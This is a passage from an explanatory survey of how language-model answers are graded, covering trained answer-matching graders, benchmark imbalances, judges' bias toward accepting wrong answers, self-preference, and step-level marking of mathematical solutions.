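Chen and colleagues' xVerify is one such family of graders. They collected responses from 19 models on 24 benchmarks and had GPT-4o label them twice. People checked the difficult cases in the training data and every case in the test data. The researchers then added likely variations, including more than 1,000 ways to phrase or format a final answer, equivalent forms of mathematical answers, and multiple-choice options with numbers instead of letters. The training set had 43,204 examples. On their own test set, the smallest xVerify model, with half a billion parameters,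 was 96.9% accurate, compared with 96.4% for GPT-4o. No rule-based framework exceeded 80%.

CompassVerifier, from Liu and colleagues, comes in sizes from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. Experts reviewed 5,000 labelled examples and noted why graders had gone wrong. The researchers grouped these explanations into more than 20 types of error and generated extra training examples for each type. They also had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite reference formulas in equivalent forms. Together, the extra examples and rewritten formulas raised the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 84.0% to 87.5% on VerifierBench, the researchers' own benchmark.

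These trained graders are much less accurate on data their developers did not create. The xVerify models score above 95% on Chen and colleagues' tests but only about 80% on VerifierBench. VerifierBench is deliberately difficult, which explains some of the drop, but a grader's accuracy on its developers' data is still a poor predictor of its accuracy on a new benchmark.

### Four benchmarks for answer matching

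Researchers now compare graders mainly on four sets of labelled responses. Each item contains a question, a reference answer, a response and a verdict on whether the response is right.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced two benchmarks, VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard. VerifyBench has 1,000 questions, divided equally among those with numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and short texts as answers. Each question comes with one right and one wrong response. For VerifyBench-Hard, the researchers generated about 1.45 million responses and had five language models grade them. They kept only the responses on which the graders split three to two, and people labelled a sample of these. The final set has 1,000 responses.

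*SCI-Verifier* (2025) introduced SCI-VerifyBench, with 500 items each in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. It includes correct answers rewritten in different but equivalent forms. Liu and colleagues selected the 2,817 items in VerifierBench by discarding responses that several models easily agreed on.

Zhao and colleagues compile results on all four benchmarks. Their comparison includes GPT-5.4-Mini, a small general model from OpenAI, used with each benchmark's official prompt and no special training. It also includes their own system, AutoVerifier, which adds code to the same model.

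| Grader | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 50.55% | 70.76% | 46.68% | 61.52% |
| Math-Verify | 66.95% | 76.00% | 60.32% | 59.92% |
| xVerify-8B-I | 91.95% | 83.10% | 80.16% | 80.80% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 86.24% | 90.80% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini, official prompt | 96.30% | 90.29% | 86.76% | 90.77% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.75% | 92.43% | 89.92% | 93.11% |

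Exact match scores higher on VerifyBench-Hard (71%) than on VerifyBench (51%) because it rejects almost every answer, and more of the answers in VerifyBench-Hard are wrong. VerifyBench-Hard has 291 right answers and 709 wrong ones, so a grader that rejected everything would score 70.9%. On VerifyBench, where half of the answers are right, the same grader would score 50%.

VerifierBench has a similar imbalance. Only 1,092 of its 2,817 items are correct, so a grader that rejected everything would score 61.2%. Exact match scores less than a point above that, and Math-Verify scores below it. The balanced accuracy of exact match would be close to 50% on all three benchmarks.

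Both research groups selected responses on which model graders disagreed, and in both cases most of these responses turned out to be wrong. This suggests that model graders tend to fail by accepting wrong answers. Yan and colleagues observed that larger models were more likely to do this, and Liu and colleagues suspect the same tendency. Rule-based checkers mostly make the opposite error of rejecting correct answers.

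Yan and colleagues' selection method also makes VerifyBench-Hard unfair to the five models used to choose its items, and it mostly explains their low scores. The five split three to two on every item, so only two or three could be right on each, and their average accuracy had to be between 40% and 60%. In the final evaluation it was 61%. GPT-4o, which was not used in the selection, scored 72.6%, and the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 87.9%.

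In the table, GPT-5.4-Mini, a general model given only a prompt, clearly beats the trained grader CompassVerifier-32B on VerifyBench and VerifyBench-Hard and roughly equals it on the other two benchmarks. This is a change from Liu and colleagues' tests in 2025, where GPT-4o averaged 76% and GPT-4.1 averaged 81% across the subject areas of VerifierBench, both far behind CompassVerifier's 91%. A small trained grader may still be cheaper for grading every attempt in a training run, but it no longer has a clear advantage in accuracy.

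Small differences in this table are weak evidence that one grader is better than another. Liu and colleagues measured CompassVerifier-32B at 89.7% on VerifyBench-Hard with their own prompt and 86.8% with the benchmark's prompt, so changing the prompt moved the score by about three points. AutoVerifier's lead over the best earlier grader is at most about half a point on any of the four benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues also ran their own tests on a 978-item version of VerifyBench-Hard, while several of the published figures in the table come from the full 1,000 items.

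Models grade some types of answer much less accurately than others, which average scores hide. On VerifierBench, CompassVerifier-32B has an F1 score of 97% for multiple-choice answers but 71% for formulas and 75% for sequences. GPT-4.1 has 91% for multiple choice and 23% for formulas. Yan and colleagues found two common mistakes of this kind. Models reject a list of solutions because its order differs from the reference, even when order is irrelevant, and they reject an unsimplified expression because it looks different, without working out whether it is equal.

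### When equivalence depends on the question

The same two answer strings, such as 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, may match for one question but not for another.

Liu and colleagues' marking rules contain many cases of this kind. An unsimplified formula that equals the reference is normally correct, but not when the question asks for the simplest form. When the reference lists several valid answers, one of them is enough unless the question asks for all. A decrease of 5 may be written as 5 or as −5. Two intervals that differ only in whether they include an endpoint don't match. To apply rules like these, a grader has to read the question as well as compare the two answers.

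Judging whether a numerical answer is close enough to the reference is harder still. Liu and colleagues excluded proofs, open-ended questions, and numerical answers without a clear tolerance from VerifierBench. This was a sensible way to get reliable labels, but accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't show how graders handle borderline numbers.

AutoVerifier tries to learn such conventions from a grader's mistakes. Zhao and colleagues started with 5,000 labelled examples and collected those where the current grader's verdict differed from the label. The system grouped recurring errors, and GPT-5.5 wrote a "rule card" for each group. A card states when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, and when to abstain. It also lists examples that support the rule and similar-looking examples where the rule must not be applied.

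If ordinary code could make the comparison, GPT-5.5 turned the card into a short program. Otherwise, the lesson went into the grader's prompt. The system admitted a program only if it handled its supporting examples, avoided errors on the counterexamples, covered new cases and made no wrong decisions on the full training set. After ten rounds, the researchers froze the system. The programs run on each answer first, and GPT-5.4-Mini decides only when all of them abstain.

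One rule lets an answer omit the unit when the question specifies it. For example, if a question asks for a torque in newton metres and the reference is "6.79Nm", the program accepts "6.79". It abstains if the response contains several possible final numbers. Another rule distinguishes the genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr, which many checkers would treat as identical because they convert text to lower case before comparing it.

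The programs decided 2,665 of the 8,295 benchmark items, or 32%, and agreed with the benchmark's label every time. They corrected 149 errors that the prompted model would have made and raised average accuracy from 91.3% to 93.1%. Strict admission seems to have been essential. When Zhao and colleagues instead tried a few generic rules, such as accepting exact matches of the final answer, the rules decided 502 items and introduced 15 new errors, making the grader slightly worse than the prompt alone.

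The method learns whatever conventions the labels contain, so if the people who labelled the 5,000 examples had been stricter about rounding, the programs would have been stricter too. The advantage over a trained model is that people can read the rules and change any they disagree with.

### Strict and lenient graders

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VerifyBench*, compared trained graders with general models on a different benchmark with the same name as Yan and colleagues'. Li, Li and colleagues' benchmark has 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. The reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote all the responses, which average more than 4,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). The table above includes no figures from this benchmark.

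The study's main conclusion is that trained graders are more accurate but reject more right answers, while general models recognise more right answers but also accept more wrong ones. It reports accuracy and recall, where recall is the share of right answers that the grader accepted, or one minus the false rejection rate. The benchmark reports that 45% of the answers are right, which makes it possible to estimate the false acceptance rate as well. These are the results for three graders that saw the whole response and could write up to 4,000 tokens before giving a verdict:

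| Grader | Accuracy | False rejection rate | Estimated false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-9B-C (trained) | 90.9% | 11.3% | 7% |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 91.1% | 6.3% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (general) | 81.9% | 6.5% | 28% |

The error rates show the trade-off, but Qwen3-14B is slightly more accurate than the trained grader, so the claim that trained graders consistently lead in accuracy is too strong. Which grader is preferable depends on how many of the benchmark's answers are right. When most are wrong, even a modest false acceptance rate adds many undeserved points, while false rejections do more damage when most are right.

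Some of the paper's recall figures may be unreliable. In one table, xVerify-9B-C has a recall of 88.7% and the smallest xVerify model has 84.8%. Another table reverses these figures, so one of the tables appears to have swapped them. Qwen2.5-7B's recall in physics also drops from 98% to 87% between two settings, although its accuracy is 86.66% in both.

The trained graders were weakest in mathematics. Even by the more favourable figure, xVerify-9B-C accepted only 65% of the right answers in mathematics, but 97% in chemistry. The xVerify models had scored around 95% on mathematics in Chen and colleagues' own data. Long responses with unusual final expressions evidently remain difficult for them.

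The limit on a grader's output length also matters. With a limit of eight tokens, the Qwen3 models returned no valid verdict because they start by reasoning and ran out of tokens. Under the same limit, xVerify-9B-C was 89.1% accurate when it received only the extracted answer and 91.0% accurate when it received the whole response. Li and colleagues therefore favour graders that read the response directly, which removes the separate extraction step and its errors.

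### When the reference answer is wrong

Every method so far assumes the reference is correct. If it is wrong, a grader that compares perfectly will reject right answers and accept any wrong answer that repeats the mistake. Using a better model doesn't help if it is told to compare the answers without solving the problem.

Liu and colleagues' annotators found some reference answers that were incomplete, cut off or badly formatted, and others that had fewer parts than the question. They labelled these items "invalid" so that a faulty reference would not count against the solver. Invalid items make up 7% of VerifierBench. General models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were much worse at recognising them than at separating right answers from wrong ones.

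Problems with references and labels also limit what the benchmarks can measure. Zhao and colleagues examined 80 items, 20 from each set, on which their grader, AutoVerifier, still disagreed with the benchmark. They judged 27 to be real errors by the grader and attributed the other 53 to a doubtful label or reference, an ambiguous question or more than one valid answer. If the same proportion holds for all the disagreements, AutoVerifier's true error rate is between 2% and 3%, not the 7% that its average score implies.

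That estimate probably makes the grader look better than it is. The researchers were assessing their own system, and they looked only at disagreements, so they would have missed cases where both the grader and the label were wrong. But it suggests that these benchmarks are close to the point where a better grader would no longer score higher. More careful labeling would now be more useful than raising a grader's accuracy by another half-point.

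### Short answers to questions about images

Questions about images often have short text answers, which the grader can check with the same methods without seeing the image. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,124 questions about PDF documents full of tables and figures. The documents average 51 pages, and the answers average about five tokens. Human annotators found the evidence and wrote the reference answers.

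Feng and colleagues use Qwen3.6-Plus to grade final answers from text alone, without the source document. It judges whether the solver's answer means the same as the reference, allowing small differences in wording but not missing or incorrect information. The researchers calibrated it against human labels and compared it with the grading method of an earlier benchmark, MMLongBench-Doc. They measured how reliably each grader scored right answers above wrong ones using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new judge's AUROC was higher by 0.135 to 0.150, a large gain.

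A grader with a reference answer doesn't need the document, because annotators have already read it. If they recorded that two bars in a chart differ by 15, the grader only has to check whether the final answer is 15. References also help when grading text. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's accuracy on VerifyBench fell from 95.8% to 78.9% when they removed the reference answers.

In this arrangement, a text-only judge cannot tell from its input whether the annotator misread the chart. If the annotator had recorded 16, the judge would fail every solver that read the chart correctly.

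Checking the reasoning is harder than checking the final answer because a short reference isn't enough to grade it. Solvers can reach the same answer by different valid routes, and the grader has to check each claim about what a page shows against the page itself. Feng and colleagues required solvers to give the pages, regions and facts behind each answer. To check the regions, they needed a judge that could see the images, and they used GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most correct answers, 78.9%, but its F1 score for locating the supporting regions was 39.7% under strict marking. No model supplied a complete chain of evidence for more than 29% of its correct answers.

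## Judging a solution without a reference answer

Without a reference answer, a judge has only the question and the solution. It can solve the problem itself and compare answers, or it can read the solution and check it for errors.

Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, give an example from school arithmetic. Mr. Ruther sold 3/5 of his land and has 12.8 hectares left. How much did he have at first? One solver writes 3/5 × x = 12.8 and arrives at 20.8. A judge that solves the problem gets 32, sees that the answers differ and rejects the solution. A judge that looks for faults can reject it without ever finding 32, because the 12.8 hectares are the 2/5 that Ruther kept, not the 3/5 he sold. (The division is wrong too, since 12.8 divided by 3/5 is about 21.3.)

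The two methods tend to make opposite errors. A judge that solves the problem incorrectly will usually reject a right answer, but it accepts a wrong one only if it happens to get the same wrong result. A judge that looks for faults can reject a solution once it finds one, but it has to check every step before it can safely accept, and it accepts a wrong answer if it overlooks the fault.

### Is checking easier than solving?

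Some solutions are clearly easier to check than to find. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, while checking a completed one takes one pass over its rows, columns and boxes. Wei points out in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that this isn't true of every task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers often takes as much work as adding them, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

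Language models show some of the same pattern. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested 37 models on nine benchmarks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025). Judging accuracy was highest relative to solving accuracy on Sudoku, 3SAT logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. This relative accuracy was lower on factual questions, where a model that lacks the relevant fact can neither produce the answer nor check it, and on matrix multiplication, which offers no obvious shortcut for checking.

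*Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers*, an ICLR 2026 paper, found that models are often worse at checking solutions than at producing them. This held across several model families and for multiple-choice reasoning, programming and multi-step problems.

That result is stranger than it may look. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability p. It could judge other solutions by solving the problem afresh and accepting only answers that match its own. Then

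- probability of accepting a right answer = p
- probability of rejecting a wrong answer ≥ p

The second probability is at least p because the judge rejects a wrong answer whenever its own is right, and also whenever it makes a different mistake. A judge of this kind would be at least as accurate at checking as at solving. So a model that does worse at checking would do better to ignore the solution until it had found its own answer. (The argument requires a single correct answer, so it doesn't cover programs, where two correct ones can look quite different.)

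The likely explanation is that seeing the solution keeps the judge from really solving the problem afresh. This seems to be why GPT-4 misjudged a solution to an elementary problem that it could solve alone. *SVSR* (2026), a study of models that check their own reasoning about images and text, compared two ways of checking. Deriving the answer again was more accurate overall but leaned heavily toward confirming the answer, which the paper attributes to the influence of the earlier reasoning. Assuming the answer and looking for a contradiction gave more balanced verdicts. The first method's higher accuracy may not mean much, since a checker can score well by passing everything when most answers are right, as *SVSR* also notes.

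A judge that looks for faults can still miss them. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* found that models miss local errors in solutions that are otherwise nearly correct. Giving the models a rubric, an explicit list of what to check, improved their accuracy. A rubric can provide some of the guidance that a reference answer would give, but someone has to write it.

### The bias toward acceptance

Judges without a reference are usually better at accepting right answers than at rejecting wrong ones. The most striking figures come from a study of feedback on school programming exercises, in which judges accepted more than 96% of valid outputs but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. QEDBench quotes these figures, though it is a benchmark for graders of mathematical proofs.

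In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same models then judged whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 items, and found only about 7.5% invalid. Most of the invalid items made an incorrect suggestion, and the rest referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

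The judges ranged from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main exception to the headline figures. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, the lowest share. The study shows a severe bias on one open-ended task, and its figures don't necessarily apply to mathematics.

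Because so little of the feedback was invalid, high overall accuracy hid the judges' bias toward accepting it. A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that the judges share. When Jain and colleagues combined all 14 judges by majority, the panel rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto an item raised that to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. The scores were more accurate when they used a small set of human labels to estimate how often each judge accepted invalid feedback and rejected valid feedback, then corrected for those errors. The largest error in any model's score was 1.2 points with this correction, compared with 2.8 with the veto. But the correction assumes that a judge's error rates are the same for every solver.

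Some of the bias seems to arise before the judge has examined the step. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) read through failures by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics solutions with known errors. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the correct result is x + 59. The judge repeated the wrong result and accepted it without recalculating. When it wrongly rejected a sound step, it tended to treat a point of style as a reasoning error. In both kinds of failure, the written explanation seemed to defend a verdict the judge had already reached.

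The researchers tested this idea by changing the judge's internal activations. They collected faulty solutions that the judge sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected. For each kind of verdict, they averaged the activations at the paragraph break just before the judge discussed the faulty step. They then subtracted the average for acceptances from the average for rejections, which gave a direction from leniency to strictness. Adding this difference at paragraph breaks made the judge stricter. In the bandage example, it now recalculated the expression and found the error, so it had been able to do the arithmetic all along.

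However, making the judge stricter in every case also made it reject more correct solutions. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues got better results by first predicting from the activations whether the whole solution was correct, then making the judge more lenient on solutions predicted to be correct and stricter on the rest. A prompt that tells the judge to be harsh may also make it reject more correct solutions, so that effect needs to be measured too.

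### Hard problems and strong solvers

A judge's error rates vary widely from solver to solver. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 15 models as both solvers and judges on 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about text. Each solver answered each question 64 times. The judges then graded a sample of the responses, balanced between right and wrong answers where possible. The paper defined a question's difficulty by how often the 15 models got it wrong.

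Judges rejected correct responses more often as questions got harder, but their detection of wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. Case studies suggested that this happened because judges often worked out their own answer for comparison, and that answer was more likely to be wrong on hard questions.

A second possible reason is that some of the "false rejections" were judges correctly objecting to the reasoning. Zhou, Xu and colleagues prompted the judge to identify any mistakes, but they counted a response as right if its final answer matched the reference. Models probably reach more right answers by luck or unsound reasoning when questions are hard, especially with multiple-choice options.

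The solver's strength affected the grading of wrong answers much more than that of right ones. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a strong one. Weak solvers often contradicted themselves, which the judge could detect. Strong solvers made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The acceptance rate for right answers was high for nearly all solvers and rose only slightly with solver strength.

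This comparison includes only questions that every solver got wrong at least once, so the strong solvers' errors weren't just on harder questions. But this filter may exaggerate the drop. A question with a faulty reference answer is very likely to pass the filter, and a judge that accepts a strong solver's right answer to it is marked wrong. Even a few such questions could matter, because strong solvers make few real mistakes.

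Stronger judges were better overall, but not in every case. On questions of medium difficulty, a judge's balanced accuracy rose steadily with its own ability to solve them. On hard mathematics questions it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard questions about reasoning in text it fell below the 50% expected from guessing. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the judge helped little when the solver was strong, because both models missed most of the wrong answers.

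The judges were mostly models from 2024 that gave a verdict after a short explanation. Unlike the others, two Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before deciding were better at catching wrong answers on easy questions than on hard ones. They still caught fewer errors from strong solvers than from weak ones. Today's models are far stronger judges, but the solvers they grade are also far stronger, and the gap between the two seems to be what matters.

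A judge is therefore most useful for filtering a weaker solver's answers. On one group of fairly easy mathematics questions, Gemma2-9B trailed the larger Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

### Judging its own answers and its family's

A model that grades its own answers is always grading a solver of equal strength, and it may also share the solver's blind spots. Lu and colleagues compared three arrangements: a model judging itself, judging other models in its family (such as larger or smaller versions of Qwen3), and judging models from other families. They measured the value of a judge with a quantity that they call verifier gain:

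- verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose 60% of a solver's answers are right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Then 78% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 18 percentage points. If the judge accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 4 points. This gain estimates how much a solver would improve if it kept trying until the judge accepted an answer. In a test with 144 pairs of solver and judge, each allowed up to ten attempts, the actual improvements followed the estimates closely.

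Models gained the most from judging solutions by other model families and the least from judging their own. Models that were better at solving problems did not gain more from judging themselves. They were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Training models to reason strengthened this pattern in the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues examined before and after training.

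One explanation is that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already checked its answer, the remaining mistakes are ones its checking doesn't catch.

Similarity between models may add to the problem. The more closely a solver's text resembled the judge's own solutions, the more often the judge accepted its wrong answers, even when the two models came from different families. Lu and colleagues conclude that judges are biased toward reasoning like their own. But solver strength could explain part of this. For a strong judge, most solvers in other families are weaker, so their mistakes are easier to catch and these solvers have more room to improve. Two strong solvers also tend to write similar solutions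 because both are correct.

A more recent experiment held the solver and its answers fixed and changed only the judge. Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, had small open models answer each question four times. When the answers differed, the researchers showed them to a judge instead of taking the usual majority vote. The judge, which did not see the vote counts, had to quote the facts each solution relied on, check the conditions for its method and say whether the solution was sound. Fixed code then chose an answer, keeping the majority's choice if no solution passed.

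The table shows the change in accuracy compared with the majority vote on GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH-500 (competition problems), and JEEBench. The last row shows the best possible result, since the judge could only choose among the answers already given.

| Who judged, and how | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver itself, structured check | −3.3 | −2.3 | −2.2 |
| Stronger separate model, structured check | +5.0 | +5.9 | +3.5 |
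| Stronger separate model, free-form reasoning | +5.6 | +9.6 | +12.7 |
| Perfect choice | about +6 | about +12 | about +18 |

With the same prompt and answers, a separate judge improved the results, while self-judging made them worse. The solvers rated their own solutions as sound about ten times as often as the separate judge did. Agrawal and colleagues had used the separate judge to help select some of the problems, which could have favoured it, but it still improved results by 2.8 to 6.7 points on the problems it hadn't helped select.

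They explain the losses by treating the vote as evidence. Let p(v) be the probability that an answer with v votes is right, and let the odds be ρ(v) = p(v) ÷ (1 − p(v)). A judge's approval should overturn a majority with m votes in favour of an answer with c votes only if

- P(approval | right answer) ÷ P(approval | wrong answer) > ρ(m) ÷ ρ(c)

For example, suppose answers with two votes are right 60% of the time and answers with one vote 20% of the time. Their odds of being right are 1.5 and 0.25, so a judge's approval justifies choosing the one-vote answer only if the judge is more than six times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. A judge that approves 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones has a ratio of 9 and should be followed. If it approves 60% of wrong answers instead, the ratio is only 1.5, and following it against the vote will do harm. Acceptance bias therefore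 makes a judge's approval a nearly worthless reason to overrule other evidence.

The separate judge was both stronger than the solver and a different model, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered more. The structured format wasn't the source of the gain, because the same judge did better when it could reason freely. This is consistent with the benefit of rubrics, because the format here made the judge state the conditions for each method itself, while a rubric from someone who knows the problem adds information that the judge may lack.

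### Self-preference between equally good answers

A judge may favour its own answers because it is biased or because they are better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations in 20 models. Each model answered 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored the answers out of ten, and the researchers treated answers scoring within a quarter of a point of each other as equally good.

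Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model, in both orders to allow for position bias. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times, then subtracted a baseline calculated from its choices between two other models' answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the other model's, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, favoured its own answers most strongly, choosing them in 74% of comparisons, compared with a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the other model's answers most strongly, choosing its own in 19% of comparisons, compared with a baseline of 42%.

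Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for style, as Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts each pair of outside answers twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge prefers one of them, the pair counts as a hit once and a miss once. The baseline therefore always equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gave the same verdict in both orders, whichever style it prefers. A judge that prefers short answers and also writes them would appear to favour its own answers, even if it couldn't recognise them.

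Neutral scores also need careful interpretation. Llama-3.2-3B scored almost zero, but it chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time, the same as the baseline. Its verdict changed with the order of the answers on nearly every pair, so it was too inconsistent to show any preference.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) also finds that style and the data used in the judge's later training both contribute to self-preference, and that changing either can reduce the bias. Yang and colleagues had the judge pick a winner on each of five qualities, including accuracy and clarity, and let the majority decide. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the most biased models.

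Both studies used open-ended requests, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge will mark its own wrong answer as correct. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is better, from the harmful kind. Harmful self-preference persisted particularly on questions the judge had answered incorrectly. Larger judges, and judges that reasoned before giving a verdict, were less prone to it. People who can check only a few verdicts by hand should therefore start with the questions the judge is likely to get wrong.

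### Predicting verdicts from style

Stephan and colleagues tested whether judges respond to style when grading mathematics. The judges saw two solutions to a problem and had to say whether both, one or neither was right. The researchers trained simple classifiers to predict these verdicts without analyzing the mathematics, using either short sequences of parts of speech, such as a noun followed by a verb, or the words in each solution, weighted toward distinctive ones. Parts of speech predicted 69% to 73% of the verdicts by four large judges, and words predicted 71% to 76%.

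The result is too weak to support the paper's inference that models judge largely independently of the reasoning. Writing style helps identify the solver, and some solvers are right much more often than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from style. The share of verdicts that can be predicted from style also means little unless we know how often a classifier would be right by always guessing the most common verdict.

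Another test in the same study gives better evidence. Stephan and colleagues took the pairs with exactly one right solution and grouped them by which solver had written it. The judges usually chose correctly when the stronger solver was right, in some cases almost always, but their accuracy was often below 20% when the weaker solver was right. That is worse than random guessing, so something about the stronger solver's wrong solutions was misleading the judges. It may have been style, but the consistent reasoning that Zhou, Xu and colleagues observed in strong solvers' mistakes would have the same effect.

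Pairs in which both solutions were wrong were the hardest. The best judges recognised more than 95% of the pairs in which both were right, but they often failed to reject both when both were wrong. This is another example of acceptance bias. Comparing two solutions may strengthen the bias, since a judge can easily accept the more plausible one even when it is wrong.

A preference for strong solvers does little harm when ranking solvers. Even the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters identified the better solver in over 90% of pairs. But when Stephan and colleagues used the judges to choose individual answers, the best two improved on the better solver by less than one point on average. A majority vote between the two solvers' answers and the judge's own answer worked at least as well.

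### Whether a written justification helps

If a convincing solution can mislead judges, they might do better without seeing it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared judging from the question and final answer alone with judging from the full written solution. The study used 40 competition problems, half with right answers and half with wrong ones. The judges were 19 undergraduates and three small language models.

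| Judge | Final answer only | With the written solution |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Language models, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| Language models, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

Much of the large apparent benefit of showing the solution to models that answer immediately comes from how the problems were chosen. Zhu and colleagues chose equal numbers of problems that models had judged correctly and incorrectly from the answer alone, so accuracy in that condition was bound to be near 50%. The last row is a fairer comparison, and there the solution added about six points, or seven more correct verdicts out of 120. The students' drop was four verdicts out of 152, which could easily be chance. This small experiment gives no sign that solutions mislead judges overall, but an average can hide harm in the cases where the answer is wrong.

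To look for that harm, the researchers split answers into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judge had assessed it correctly from the answer alone. They measured the judge's accuracy with the solution in each group and averaged the four results, so that guessing would score 0.5. They applied this measure to solutions from models at different stages of training.

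Training made the solvers much more accurate but did not make their mistakes easier to catch. One stage of training, direct preference optimisation, teaches a model to write responses like those that people preferred. When judges saw only the answers from Tulu 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model, they accepted some wrong answers to school-arithmetic problems. After reading the solutions, they rejected 72% of these wrong answers from the model before this stage, but only 60% from the model after it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made all the solutions more fluent and so removed signs of error.

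Across seven models, the most accurate solvers tended to write the solutions that were least useful for catching their mistakes. This agrees with the drop in detection that Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured. In both studies, the problem occurred mainly with wrong answers.

New information helped the judges, but rewriting the solutions in another style or adding statements of the solver's confidence did not. For mathematics, this meant comparing a solution with the solver's other attempts at the same problem and rewriting it to expose any inconsistencies. For factual questions, it meant adding the results of an outside fact-check.

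## Marking the steps of a written solution

Step marking shows where the reasoning in a solution went wrong, which a single verdict on the whole solution does not. The marker either labels every step as right or wrong, or identifies only the first wrong step and answers "none" if the whole solution seems correct. Both tasks can be done by a prompted language model or by a process reward model, which gives each step a score that researchers convert to a label with a threshold. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) treats the first step that scores below 0.5 as the first error.

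Researchers often score both tasks with the same formula:

- balanced F1 = 2 × R × W ÷ (R + W)

When the marker labels every step, R is the share of correct steps it passed and W is the share of wrong steps it flagged, pooled across all solutions. When it instead names the first error, R is the share of correct solutions for which it answered "none", and W is the share of flawed solutions for which it correctly identified the first wrong step.

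Balanced F1 gives lopsided markers lower scores than balanced accuracy does. A marker that passes everything scores zero on balanced F1 but 50% on balanced accuracy. The ordinary F1 score uses precision (here, the share of flagged steps that are wrong) in place of R.

In the first-error task, a marker can fail on a faulty solution by accepting it as correct or by identifying the wrong step as the first error. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues count these as separate kinds of mistake, but the score doesn't distinguish them. A marker that rejects most faulty solutions can therefore still have a low W if it often picks the wrong step.

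### Steps that follow from an error

Suppose step one of a solution is 1 + 1 = 3, and step two adds 5 to get 8. The addition in step two is valid, but the result is wrong. Some teachers would give step two full credit, a practice known as "error carried forward". Others would mark it wrong because it depends on a wrong step. Both rules are reasonable, but they give step two opposite labels.

Asking only for the first error avoids this choice. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes that approach and is the standard test for step marking. It has 3,400 solutions to problems that range from school arithmetic (GSM8K) through competition problems (MATH) to olympiad level (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics looked for the first error in each, using a reference solution.

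Three annotators read each solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more until three agreed, and dropped the solution if three never did. The team lost about 30% of the solutions during annotation, probably including many of the hardest to mark, so the scores may overstate how accurately the models mark solutions.

The labels also show how many solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. The share was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. The models that wrote the solutions date from 2024 and were weak by current standards, but the sample is far larger than the 32 questions on which Mang and colleagues examined stronger models.

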